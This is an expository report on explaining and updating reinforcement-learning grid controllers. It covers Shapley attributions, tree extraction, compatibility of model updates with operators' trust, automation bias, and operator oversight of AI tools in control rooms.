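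Other groups report similar gains in simulation. In *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zhang, Yue and Wang found that their agent acted sooner and more effectively than a traditional relay. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (2021) describes a fault after which a learned controller restored the voltage at one bus and the relays did not. *Make Safe Decisions in Power System* (2024) presents a method for choosing emergency actions before a fault occurs, tested on the 39-bus grid and a model of the Guangdong provincial grid. Preparing actions in advance would give a person time to review them.

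Later PNNL work used much larger grids. *Convergence of AI, Physics, Computing, and Control for Intelligent Power System Control* (Huang, 2023) gives five seconds as the maximum time to calculate a response. On a synthetic Texas grid with about 3,000 buses, an agent controlling 258 substations beat rule-based relays in 99.7 percent of 56,000 test scenarios and disconnected 26 percent less demand on average. An engineer would want to see the other 170 or so scenarios first. The slides also describe a demonstration with recorded snapshots from the US utility PacifiCorp and list explainable reinforcement learning as future work.

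### Which measurements drove one decision

Feature attribution divides credit for a single decision among the measurements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control*, applied a method based on Shapley values, which come from the theory of sharing a joint payoff fairly. Let f(S) be the network's score for an action when the measurements in the set S have their actual values and all the others have typical ones. The Shapley value of measurement i is

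φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where n is the number of measurements and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. It is the average change in the score when i switches from typical to actual, over all the orders in which the measurements could switch.

Suppose an agent disconnects customers when its score exceeds 3. The score is 0 with typical voltage and demand, 4 with only the actual voltage, 1 with only the actual demand, and 9 with both. Voltage adds 4 points if it is included first and 8 if it is included second, so it gets the average, 6. Demand adds 1 or 5, so it gets 3. These values always add up to the total change, here 9. A set of 110 inputs has about 10³³ subsets, so programs have to approximate the values.

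Demand contributed a third of the score, but with typical demand the score would still have been 4 and the agent would still have disconnected customers. An operator could easily misread the attribution, because it explains the score rather than what would have changed the decision. The attribution also depends on which values are chosen as typical. Setting one voltage to normal while its neighbour stays at 0.6 p.u. may create a state that the grid can never be in, where the network's output can be arbitrary.

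### Training a tree to imitate the network

Policy extraction describes the whole policy instead of one decision. Engineers train a decision tree to choose the same actions as the network. The tree is a branching series of tests, such as "is the voltage at bus 4 below 0.82 p.u.?", and each path ends in a leaf that specifies an action.

Researchers first run the trained network in a simulator and record each state with the action the network chose. A program then searches for the test that best separates the actions. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each action. Suppose the network did nothing in 60 of 100 recorded states and disconnected customers in the other 40. The impurity is then 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. If the test "voltage below 0.82 p.u." puts all 40 disconnections and four of the other states on one side, the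 average impurity of the two sides, weighted by their number of states, falls to 0.07. The program repeats the search within each side until the decision tree reaches its permitted size.

Recordings of a good network rarely show what to do in bad states, because the network avoids them. An imperfect tree will sometimes reach those states and then choose badly. *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues, 2023) explains this problem and proposes running the tree, recording the states it reaches, adding them to the data with the actions the network would have taken there, and training the tree again. The experiments started with 20,000 samples and added 1,000 per round. On a set of standard control problems, none of them a power grid, this worked better than using the network's own recordings. In a spacecraft landing simulation with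 eight inputs, a tree only two tests deep could land the craft.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Oblique Decision Tree Enabled Policy Extraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extracted an oblique decision tree for under-voltage load shedding. A test in an oblique tree can combine several measurements, for example "0.6 times the voltage at bus 4 plus 0.4 times the voltage at bus 7 is below 0.85". The tree therefore needs fewer tests, but each is harder to read. Dai and colleagues report that their tree performed better than the network it was extracted from and than two other kinds of tree. They propose using it to explain the policy to operators and to replace the network in field devices with little computing power.

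### A copy that outperformed the original

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, give more detail on a related task. They trained a network to switch equipment on a simulated 14-substation grid, then extracted a tree from states in which at least one line was above 85 percent of its limit. They also trained a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 trees. Each test run lasted up to three weeks of simulated time:

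| Controller | Nodes | Same action as network | Average steps survived | Runs completed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | – | 1,584 | 3 |
| Neural network | – | – | 3,884 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 199 | 78.3% | 4,728 | 59 |
| Random forest | 190,628 | 63.3% | 4,728 | 59 |

The readable tree performed no worse than the network, at least on this small grid, but the network was a weak baseline. Dmitruka and Freivalds write that its training had only partly converged and that it still chose some actions at random, while the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. Running the network without randomness would show how much of the tree's improvement came from that change alone.

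The tree agreed with the network far more often than the forest did, but both survived almost exactly the same number of steps, so agreement was evidently a poor guide to performance here. Both copies may have relied on the same few actions, since one branch near the top of the tree covers 89.6 percent of the samples and leads mainly to a single rearrangement of one substation. Thayer and Overbye found something similar when they counted the actions of their rebuilt voltage agent.

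The average results also do not show a dangerous overload in one run that the tree completed, when it briefly pushed a line above 120 percent of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds conclude that the tree is "not a safety-certified system" and would need separate action filters and a fallback.

For load shedding, overall agreement could be even more misleading. If a network disconnects customers in 200 of 10,000 recorded decisions, a tree that never disconnects anyone agrees with it 98 percent of the time. Engineers should therefore report agreement separately for the decisions in which the network disconnected customers. Small errors also accumulate over an event. If a tree matches the network on 99 percent of decisions and its errors are independent, it has only a 45 percent chance of matching all 80 decisions in an eight-second event.

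### From explaining a policy to explaining an update

To compare an old and a new version of a load-shedding agent, engineers need a fixed library of cases that each combine a snapshot with a simulated fault, like the 960 scenarios that Huang and colleagues used. Stored snapshots alone, as suggested for switching agents, would reveal little because both versions would usually do nothing.

A program runs the old version and checks what the new one would do at every step. Where their choices differ, it saves the state and runs each version separately from there to the end of the event. Separate runs are needed because the first different action changes the voltages, so later choices are no longer responses to the same situation. The program then repeats the process with the new version in control, since that version may reach states the old one never did.

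The following figures are invented. A library contains 1,000 cases, and the two versions behave identically in 950:

| Difference | Cases | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer customers disconnected, recovery on time | 38 | 60 MW | 40 MW |
| More customers disconnected, recovery on time | 9 | 40 MW | 50 MW |
| Recovery too late | 3 | 60 MW, 0.95 p.u. after 1.3 s | 40 MW, 0.95 p.u. after 2.1 s |

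The versions agree in 95 percent of cases, and the new one disconnects 730 MW less in total. Ranking by megawatts alone would not separate the three late recoveries from the 38 improvements. The program should list the cases that break a limit first and rank only the rest by demand disconnected. An engineer can then read three cases instead of 50 and check whether they share a feature, such as a hot evening and a fault near the same bus.

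Engineers choose the test cases, as with the simulated outages proposed for testing the Jiangsu agent, so three in 1,000 is not an estimate of how often things would go wrong during real faults. Operators may also need to be told about the 38 improvements, because people who have learned how an old version behaves can make worse decisions after it improves.

Larger agents complicate the comparison. The PNNL agent for a 300-bus grid sets a continuous amount at each of 46 substations, so any update changes almost every action slightly, and engineers would have to decide which differences are too small to report. Updates can also come quickly. *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy with a short list of extra inputs. When grid conditions change, a program searches for better values of these inputs and leaves the network's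 parameters alone, which takes about five minutes. Nobody could read a new list of differences that often, so engineers would have to test the policy in advance across the permitted range of the extra inputs. They could check the sensitivities in the Swiss controller against a grid model, but they could not check these inputs that way.

### Showing people where two agents disagree

Some evidence that people can use such comparisons comes from Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*. Their program runs two agents together until they choose different actions, follows each separately for a few steps, then returns to the point of disagreement and continues. It ranks each disagreement by

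|V(s₁) − V(s₂)|,

where s₁ and s₂ are the states the two agents reach and V is the sum of both agents' own estimates of how good a state is. Viewers see video clips of the five highest-ranked disagreements.

In the first experiment, 74 people recruited online tried to identify the better of two agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. Some saw the agents' disagreements, and others saw a separate summary of each agent's most important moments. Those who saw the disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs of agents, including one pair whose average scores were only 10 percent apart. Some people who saw the separate summaries thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog jumping back and forth between logs. The two groups were about equally confident, so confidence was no guide to which explanation had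 worked.

The second experiment had mixed results. Forty-five people judged which of two simulated drivers gave higher priority to goals such as speed or keeping its distance. Showing disagreements helped significantly in one comparison, mostly because the other summary happened to show one driver only in the bottom lane. On another question, showing disagreements led to worse results, though not significantly, because the clips showed a cautious driver speeding along an empty lane. Participants had no clear preference between the methods.

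Operators know far more about grids than these participants knew about the agents, so the size of the benefit may not carry over. The risk of misleading clips applies more generally, so a reviewer who sees five examples should also see how many similar cases there are. A grid company should also rank disagreements by simulated voltages instead of the agents' own ratings. If neither version has learned that a certain fault leads to collapse, both will rate the outcomes as similar and the disagreement will drop down the list. A simulation avoids this problem, provided its model of the grid is right.

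*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) builds on this method by collecting the states each agent reaches after a disagreement and using them to compare the agents' preferences. For a load-shedding update, this could reveal, for example, that the new version generally disconnects fewer customers but allows slower recovery.

### Why comparing the explanations is unreliable

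Comparing trees extracted from each version can be misleading, because the trees can differ even if the network's behaviour is the same. Voltages at neighbouring buses fall together, so a test on bus 4 and a test on bus 7 may separate the recorded actions almost equally well. A few different samples can change which test comes first, and then every test below it can change as well. Engelhardt and colleagues found that their oblique trees varied so much with the random starting numbers that they trained ten each time and kept the best. Engineers can measure this effect by extracting two trees from the same version. Differences between versions are worth investigating only if they are larger than the differences between those two trees.

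Comparing the trees by eye could also miss a real change in behavior. If an update lowers one threshold from 0.82 to 0.78 p.u., the trees before and after it look nearly identical, but the agent now waits for a deeper voltage dip before it sheds load.

Attributions have a similar weakness. Suppose one version uses the reading from sensor A and the next uses the average of sensors A and B, which normally agree. The attribution for A falls by half, although the actions stay the same. The change matters only if one sensor fails. Engineers would see its effect by adding a sensor failure to the library and comparing the two versions' actions.

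A tree can still help once the replay has found the differences. Engineers could label each case "same" or "different" and train a small tree to separate the two groups. Its tests would describe where the update changed the agent's behaviour, for example "demand above 110 percent and a fault near bus 15". Engineers could then check that description against the listed cases.

### Deploying the tree or only consulting it

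If the network stays in control and the tree serves only as an explanation, the tree will sometimes be wrong about what the network will do. In the study by Dmitruka and Freivalds, the tree would have mispredicted the network's preferred action in more than one in five stressed states. The network also relied mainly on line loadings, whereas the tree relied mainly on which busbar each piece of equipment was connected to. An operator who used the tree to explain the network's decision might therefore give a plausible reason that had little to do with it. Stieger (2025), in *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution*, added certainty levels to trees extracted from controllers for heating and cooling buildings. Adding similar levels to a grid controller's tree could warn operators where the tree is unreliable.

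Deploying the tree removes this mismatch, because the rules that people read are the rules in control. A program could also check all 100 leaves to confirm, for instance, that none disconnects customers while all voltages are above 0.95 p.u. Such a proof about the policy is much harder to obtain for a network with 96,000 parameters. It would not prove that voltage recovers after a fault, which still takes a simulation of the grid. Laflamme turns an extracted tree into a look-up table and asks how large it must be to keep the network's performance. For an agent with 258 continuous outputs, the tree or table might be too large for anyone to read.

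Frequent updates also weaken the case for deployment, because a new tree twice a week could give operators a differently arranged set of rules each time, even when little had changed. Engineers could instead fix the tests and their order, and let learning change only the thresholds within set ranges. Each update would then be a short list of old and new numbers. The fixed structure would probably reduce performance somewhat, and learning could not add a test for an unforeseen danger.

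## An experiment on updates that improve a system and worsen its users' decisions

An operator who receives advice from a program learns from experience which advice to trust. If developers then replace the program with a more accurate one, that experience may mislead the operator. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this with people working alongside an AI system in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), and found that some updates made the system more accurate but the people's decisions worse.

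### The assembly-line experiment

The participants, members of the public working online, played inspectors who had to decide whether each object on a simulated assembly line was defective. They could accept an AI system's recommendation or choose an option that stood for doing the work themselves. They lost more for accepting a wrong recommendation than they earned for accepting a right one, as in jobs where mistakes are expensive.

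The participants knew nothing about the objects that would help them judge a recommendation, and could learn where the system tended to fail only from feedback. Its mistakes followed a pattern linked to the objects' visible features, so an attentive participant could work out when to accept its advice and when to override it. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, a summary of the research, explains that the test platform leaves out the details of problem-solving to focus on people's expectations of when the system will fail, which psychologists call a mental model.

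Partway through, the researchers replaced the system with a more accurate version. Some updates were compatible, meaning the system stayed reliable wherever it had been reliable before, while incompatible updates introduced mistakes on objects that the old version had judged correctly. Teams benefited from compatible updates, but incompatible ones could reduce their performance. People kept accepting the system's advice where experience had taught them to trust it, and some of that advice was now wrong.

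### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure this property with a compatibility score:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right).

Suppose the old version is right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one in 90, but only 72 of the original 80 remain right:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 2 |

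The score is 72/80 = 0.90. The system now makes 10 errors instead of 20, but eight of the 10 are in cases the old version got right. Suppose an operator has learned exactly which 20 cases the old version gets wrong, handles those herself without mistakes, and accepts the other 80 recommendations. Before the update, she and the system together make no errors. If she keeps the same habits afterwards, they make eight, and she also does 18 cases by hand that the new version would have got right.

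Her losses depend on the penalty for errors. If a correct acceptance earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and working alone earns nothing, her score falls from 80 to 72 − 32 = 40, then rises to 90 once she has learned the new pattern. The update therefore raises her average score only if she relies on her old habits for less than a fifth of the time the version is in service. For an agent retrained twice a week, as in Jiangsu, that is about 17 hours. Operators work in shifts, so some might not have used the new version by then.

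A score of 0.90 is what two systems with these accuracies would achieve if their errors were unrelated, because the new version would get 90 percent of the old version's 80 correct cases right. If all of the new version's errors fell on those 80 cases, the score would still be 0.875. Engineers should therefore compare the score with the new version's overall accuracy, since a score no higher than that means the update has done nothing in particular to preserve what users had learned.

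### Retraining with a penalty for new errors

Bansal and colleagues examined three high-stakes classification tasks and found that ordinary machine-learning methods did not produce compatible updates. Those methods minimise the total error, so they treat a new mistake the same as an old one. The researchers proposed adding a penalty for new mistakes. For each training case, the program minimises

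L + λ·s·L,

where L is the new version's error on that case, s is 1 if the old version got the case right and 0 if it did not, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 2, an error on a case that the old version handled correctly counts three times as much as one on a case that it had already got wrong.

In the example above, developers might choose between the version with 10 errors, eight of them new, and another with 12 errors, two of them new. Counting each error once and adding λ for each new one gives totals of 10 + 8λ and 12 + 2λ. The less accurate version has the lower total if λ is greater than one third. Its compatibility is 78/80 = 0.975.

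In tests on the three tasks, this method let developers balance accuracy against compatibility and produce more compatible updates that were still accurate. The participants on the assembly line did not use systems retrained this way, so the evidence that the method would help people is indirect. It combines these test results with a separate result about how people respond to new errors.

Compatibility limits the harm from an update, but it doesn't ensure that users benefit. If the new version kept all 80 correct answers and added 10 more, an unchanged routine would lead the operator to no errors, but she would still do 20 cases by hand. To reduce that work, she has to find out which of those cases the new version can handle.

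*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user's history, because users may have learned to rely on a system for different kinds of cases. On one dataset, this improved the trade-off by an average of 12.7 percent, but the benefit varied widely between users. This method would be hard to apply in a control room, where operators on different shifts share the same program.

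### New errors in commercial updates

Updates that introduce new errors are also common outside the laboratory. In *Model ChangeLists*, Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024) compared versions of six commercial services that tag images or answer questions. They found 63 cases in which an update improved overall performance but made it significantly worse on an identifiable group of inputs. Between 2020 and 2022, for example, Google's image-tagging service became 17.7 percentage points less accurate at recognising people in black-and-white pictures. An update to OpenAI's GPT-3 improved its score on 21.2 percent of questions and lowered it on 14 percent.

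The providers' release notes gave users little warning. Microsoft's note on one of the updates mentioned only "general performance and AI quality improvements". Eyuboglu and colleagues interviewed people in the industry and showed them a more detailed list of changes. The interviewees said they wanted such reports and would use them, but their opinions do not show whether the lists would lead to better decisions.

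### Do people notice an unannounced update?

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to find matches for photographs from the American Civil War using face-recognition software. Each person searched eight times, and the software randomly used an old or a new model each time. After every search but the first, participants said whether the model had changed. They were right 48.87 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, even though the interface showed the number of results, which averaged 378 for the old model and 20 for the new one.

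In this experiment, unlike the assembly-line one, an unannounced update did not make people's decisions worse. Participants found 62.64 percent of the correct matches in the results with the new model, compared with 56.05 percent with the old one, and how often their chosen matches were right did not change significantly. But the model could change from one search to the next, so participants had little chance to learn where the old one failed. They also compared the photographs themselves, whereas the assembly-line participants could not judge the objects by looking. The experiment therefore shows that people can easily miss an update, but it does not show that new errors are harmless once people have learned to rely on a system.

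Mohanty and colleagues then told 10 regular users of a photo-identification website that a new model was available and let them switch between the two. Over two weeks, the users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. One user reported that a face the old model ranked second was missing from the new model's results. Users also developed conflicting theories about how the models worked, and some thought the old one was slower, although both took the same time. Being told about the update made users look for differences but did not give them an accurate picture of what had changed. Because the researchers recorded only preferences, the study cannot show whether knowing about the update improved anyone's identifications.

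### Does explaining an update help?

An explanation can affect what people say about a system without changing how they use it. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, told participants that an AI system was being updated halfway through a series of decisions, such as whether a mushroom was poisonous. The system showed the two features that contributed most to each recommendation, and the update changed these explanations by different amounts for different groups. Participants noticed the changes, but there was no reliable evidence that they followed the recommendations more or less often. In a task about loans, which participants already knew something about, their stated trust and satisfaction changed when the new explanations fitted that knowledge better or worse.

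Wang and Yin gave every group the same recommendations, so their experiment isolates the effect of the explanations but does not test whether explanations help people avoid new errors. It does suggest that a grid company should not judge an explanation by asking operators whether they trust the system. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) compared ways to restore trust after an AI system makes mistakes and found that denial worked least well. Restoring trust can be the wrong goal, though, because it would increase the harm if an update has made the system less reliable.

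Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Assessing Policy Updates*. They analysed results from 280 people who corrected an agent's moves in a simple computer game where the agent collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each of five rounds, a program proposed a new policy that fitted the corrections. After a warning that an update could make the agent worse, most participants watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them.

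The scene people watched strongly affected how well they judged an update. When the update was harmful overall, people who saw both policies in the scene they had just corrected chose correctly only 42.0 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Those who saw a scene chosen to maximise the difference in scores were right 72.7 percent of the time. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations. People who saw the scene they had corrected were better at judging improvements in that scene, recognising 89.8 percent of good updates, compared with 77.7 percent for the group shown the greatest contrast.

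Even with the better demonstrations, people accepted more than a quarter of the harmful updates. The program could choose an informative scene because it knew the true score of each policy. For a grid controller, engineers would need an accurate simulation to choose scenes this way.

Another group received only a written notice of each update. Their final agents scored lowest, averaging 8.11 points compared with 9.77 for those shown the greatest contrast. However, they had to accept every update, so their result does not show whether a notice alone would have helped them reject a bad one.

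Telling people where a system fails looks more promising than telling them only that it has changed. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), participants who received descriptions of an AI system's typical failures learned more quickly when to override it on a review task and a bird task. They were also more accurate from the start on the bird task and a satellite-image task. The paper suggests using new descriptions to correct users' expectations after an incompatible update, but its experiments included no such update.

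People's expectations may also be slow to change. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), 240 people made 7,200 decisions about whether to rely on an AI system's recommendations. After each decision, they learned whether the AI had been right and said how likely it was to be right in future. The analysis is meant to separate learning from inertia, the tendency to keep an old expectation despite new evidence. A grid company could likewise record what people do and what they expect, to check whether a notice about an update has worked.

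None of these experiments let people learn one version's errors, then introduced an incompatible update and told only some of them where the new errors were. That comparison would show whether this information can restore the performance lost on the assembly line. *Update Opacity* (2026), a conceptual paper, argues that the problem is separate from explaining a single model, because users need to know how a change affects the reliance they have built up. The experiments are consistent with that view, but they provide stronger support for describing how behaviour has changed than for explaining each recommendation.

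### How far the result applies to a control room

No experiment of this kind appears to have been published with grid operators. Microsoft described the assembly-line platform as at an early stage and planned to extend it to users with different levels of expertise. Operators understand the grid and can run a simulation before following a recommendation, so they may catch new errors that the participants could not. But they may have relied on the old version for years, which could make their habits harder to change.

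The result applies most directly to a program that advises operators, as the Jiangsu agent probably did. It applies less directly to inverters and load-shedding agents, because nobody has time to accept or reject their actions. An update could still mislead operators about how such equipment will respond after the loss of a line. The assembly-line experiment makes this risk plausible but did not test planning.

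The compatibility score counts all new errors equally, but on a grid some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose the old version handles 80 cases correctly. Mishandling any of the 79 routine cases would cause 1 unit of harm, and mishandling the other case, a line failure, would cause 1,000. An update that newly mishandles eight routine cases has a compatibility of 0.90, while one that newly mishandles only the line failure has a compatibility of 0.99, although it is far more dangerous. Weighting each case by the harm that mishandling it would cause changes the scores to 0.99 and 0.07. Similarly, in the load-shedding example, if the old version restored the voltage in time in all 1,000 test cases, the new one would have a compatibility of 0.997 despite its three late recoveries.

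Engineers also have to define a correct action before they can calculate the compatibility score. For load shedding, they could require the controller to restore the voltage in time without disconnecting more than a set amount of demand. The score would then depend on that limit, and an update could change how many customers lose power without affecting it.

Participants on the assembly line received frequent feedback, which grid operators would not get about rare faults. With eight new errors in every 100 cases, a user encounters one about every dozen cases. If a new error appears only after a particular power line fails, operators may not see it before developers update the controller again. They would have to learn about it from a simulated case before the update takes control.

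## What control-room operators need from AI

A simulated case can warn operators about one new error. Whether the warning helps depends on how they work with the program, especially on whether the operator or the program acts while the other monitors. A November 2024 NERC white paper on AI in real-time operations distinguishes three modes. In active control, the program itself changes the grid. As a co-pilot, it shares a task with the operator. In decision support, it gives the operator information or recommendations.

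### Who has the final input

According to the white paper, operators should have the final input. This works for a program that advises, as the Jiangsu agent probably did, because an operator has up to five minutes to accept or refuse its set-points. Inverters and load-shedding agents act too fast for that, so operators' final input has to be deciding which version runs, how far its parameters may move and when to switch it off.

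In 2004, the psychologist Gary Klein and four colleagues set out four requirements for people and programs that work together. Both sides must agree to work together, be able to predict each other's actions, be able to redirect each other, and maintain a shared understanding of the situation. An unannounced update to a controller can make its actions harder for operators to predict and undermine that shared understanding.

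NERC's white paper also warns that how much operators should rely on a continuously learning system may change from day to day. Suppose that checking a recommendation always reveals any error, and that acting on a wrong recommendation is 10 times as bad as spending the effort to check one. Accepting recommendations unchecked then makes sense if less than 10 percent of them are wrong. If an update raises the error rate from 5 percent on Monday to 15 percent on Tuesday, an operator who was right to accept recommendations unchecked on Monday should check each one on Tuesday.

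The operator would be slow to notice that change from experience alone. With 20 recommendations a day, she should expect one error on Monday and three on Tuesday. If she treats three errors in a day as a warning, she has a 40 percent chance of missing the change on Tuesday, and about an 8 percent chance of a false alarm on any day like Monday. These odds assume that she knows by evening which recommendations were wrong, and on a grid she often won't. She therefore needs an error rate from tests of the current version.

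### Habitual acceptance and losing track of the grid

Automation bias is the tendency to give a program's output too much weight relative to other evidence. It can lead an operator to follow a wrong recommendation even when her instruments contradict it, or to overlook a problem because the program raised no alarm.

Operators tend to accept advice out of habit when it is usually right. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong and an operator checks ten per shift, she finds an error about once every 20 shifts. The other checks take time from work that seems more useful, so it is reasonable for her to check less. But then she is less likely to notice when an update makes the advice worse.

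Watching instead of acting also makes it harder to take over. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system (a program that applies stored rules), which then failed. People with poorer situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next) took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much control people kept was a major factor. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

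The loss affected people's understanding of the situation more than their perception of the data, so a screen that shows every voltage may not be enough. An operator who chooses the reactive power set-points herself learns which power stations have little reactive power in reserve. If she has approved a program's set-points all evening, she may have seen the same numbers without working this out, and would have to do it after the program failed. In Spain in April 2025, operators would have had less than a minute for this once the voltage began its final rise.

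In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber tested how much of a task a program should do. They divided a simulated control task into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out, and assigned these steps to the person, the computer or both. Thirty people took part, and the automation failed several times. Letting the computer carry out the chosen action helped most while the automation worked, but people who had stopped doing this themselves recovered less well when it failed.

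Their results raise doubts about the idea of a co-pilot. When the person and the computer generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did so alone. When the computer chose among the options, workload was lower and situation awareness was higher, but performance improved only slightly. Sharing a task is therefore not always a good compromise between manual and automatic control, and a grid company would have to test which steps to share.

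Both experiments used laboratory tasks, and trained grid operators may keep a better understanding of a system they know well than the participants did. They may also have gone years without a serious failure of the tools they depend on, far longer than any participant. When automation is reliable, a person who intervenes may only add delay or a mistake. The reason to keep operators involved is to handle the conditions in which the automation fails, so a comparison on ordinary days would understate the value of involving them.

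### RAND's simulated grid

The experiments concern one person and one program, but a grid has many companies whose decisions affect each other. A more capable program at each company could make the whole system worse. Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025) explored this possibility in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper for RAND, a US research organisation. The paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

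The players are generating companies, which choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which choose how much demand to serve on behalf of groups of customers. The paper calls both "operators", but neither does the job of a control-room operator. The model measures overall efficiency as

benefit to consumers − cost of generation − λ·|demand + losses − generation|,

where a large λ makes any mismatch between supply and demand expensive. Each player's own payoff includes the same penalty, so selfish players still have a reason to balance the grid.

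In each round, the simulation cuts some players off from communication and picks one player to reconsider its decision. If that player is connected, it chooses action a with probability

e^(T·u(a)) / Σ e^(T·u(b)),

where u(a) is its payoff from a, the sum runs over all the actions b it can consider, and T controls how strongly it favours the best one. With two actions worth 2 and 1, it chooses the better one 73 percent of the time if T = 1 and 99.3 percent of the time if T = 5. Poor choices become rare but never impossible.

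Tapia and colleagues gave "AI-enhanced" four separate meanings and tested each on its own:

| AI-enhanced players can | How the simulation represents it | Effect of wide adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Consider more options | They choose among all actions, others only among actions close to their current one | More runs fall into an inefficient state |
| Decide faster | The simulation picks them more often | Runs settle in a stable state |
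| Stay connected | They are half as likely to lose communication | Runs settle in a stable state |
| Choose better | They have a higher T | Runs settle in a stable state |

For each meaning, they varied the number of adopters from one to about a dozen of each type of player and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds per setting. With a single adopter of each type choosing from the full range of actions, efficiency rose steadily but slowly. With more adopters it rose faster, but in a growing number of runs it then dropped to a much lower level. In the researchers' rerun of the original model, efficiency never recovered after falling to this level.

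Suppose, for illustration, that a generator produces 50 MW and can choose only 45, 50 or 55 MW. A poor choice creates a mismatch of 5 MW, which the next player can probably correct. If the generator can choose anything up to 100 MW, one poor choice can create a mismatch of 50 MW. Players that move in steps of 5 MW would need ten correct moves in a row to remove it. Another player with the full range could remove it in one move, but that player might be the wrong type, have too little capacity or make a poor choice too.

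Wider adoption therefore lowers efficiency only when the adopters' actions are unrestricted, they make up a large share of the players, and they sometimes choose badly. The paper doesn't make clear how large the share must be. In one place it describes the most stable of these cases as having three adopters of each type, and in another as having six.

Restricting the adopters to small steps removed the collapse, but efficiency was still lower than in runs with few unrestricted adopters. It settled at about −970,000 on the model's scale, where values closer to zero are better, compared with about −4.5 million in the inefficient state and an average of about −15,000 in those runs. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a somewhat wider limit on step size might recover part of the lost efficiency.

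These results provide very little evidence about how people behave. Tapia and colleagues assumed that players without AI would consider only small changes, perhaps from caution, and did not measure whether real companies behave this way. Every player in the original model could evaluate every action, so the "AI-enhanced" players are the original players, and the "human" players are the same players restricted to small changes. The simulation shows that small steps can stabilise this particular game, and the result would be the same if programs took the small steps and people took the large ones.

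RAND's account for general readers, *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, says that operators without AI "struggled to make sense" of the others' unexpected moves, but the model does not represent confusion or understanding. In the model, players also do not learn and lines cannot overload. Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight or restricting AI to less critical positions. Their results support only the restriction, because they did not simulate a supervisor. They also could not fully reproduce the original model's results, and they expect that other decision algorithms might perform better.

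### Tools on trial in 2025 and 2026

Grid companies and laboratories are mostly trying out tools that advise people. In the Netherlands, the transmission company TenneT has used GridOptions, which searches for ways to relieve the next day's overloads by switching equipment and leaves the choice to an operator. Because the plan is for the next day, there are hours to simulate and question it, which there would not be during a fault.

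Several American projects use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Argonne National Laboratory says its GridMind interprets the results of grid calculations and explains them in ordinary language. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a tool built at the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory) that helps operators deal with alarms. The tool's AI model runs on the premises, which should make it easier for a grid company to control when the model changes.

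AI decision-support tools could save operators time, and ERCOT expects decision support to help its operators make faster and better-informed decisions. But the tools could also take over the interpretation that keeps operators aware of the state of the grid. A tool's explanation can be wrong, and fluent wording makes it easier for operators to accept it without checking.

PNNL (2026) announced on 27 July that it would work with Amazon Web Services on tools for emergencies, threats and rapid changes in supply and demand. Because language models on their own can give false answers, the researchers plan to combine them and other pattern-finding programs with explicit knowledge of physics. This approach is called neuro-symbolic AI. PNNL says the tools might support decisions such as how to arrange power shutoffs during wildfires or keep power flowing in a hurricane.

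The tests will take place in PNNL's Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center, which PNNL describes as a control-room simulator that researchers and companies use to model grid operations. The tools will therefore not control a live grid. A simulator would be a good place to test whether operators notice an update, and to run the comparison missing from the assembly-line research.

None of these developers appears to let a tool retrain itself on a live grid, but a tool can still change in service when its supplier updates the AI model. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that such an update can alter the tool's behaviour without appearing in the record of software settings that a US grid company keeps for security. For an operator, the result is the same as periodic retraining, except that her company may not know about it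 either.

EPRI, a research institute funded by electricity companies, is preparing an AI risk framework with NERC and more than 20 other organisations. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, the framework will include templates in which suppliers and grid companies document an AI system's risks. These templates could require suppliers to describe the effects of the first version and each later one.

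### Preparing operators for an update

Operators first need notice that the program has changed. Each operator should receive it at the start of her first shift with the new version, because a message sent at release would miss anyone off duty. The program's screen should also show which version is in control. Operators need the same notice if engineers restore an old version or switch to the fallback controller, because that also changes what the equipment will do.

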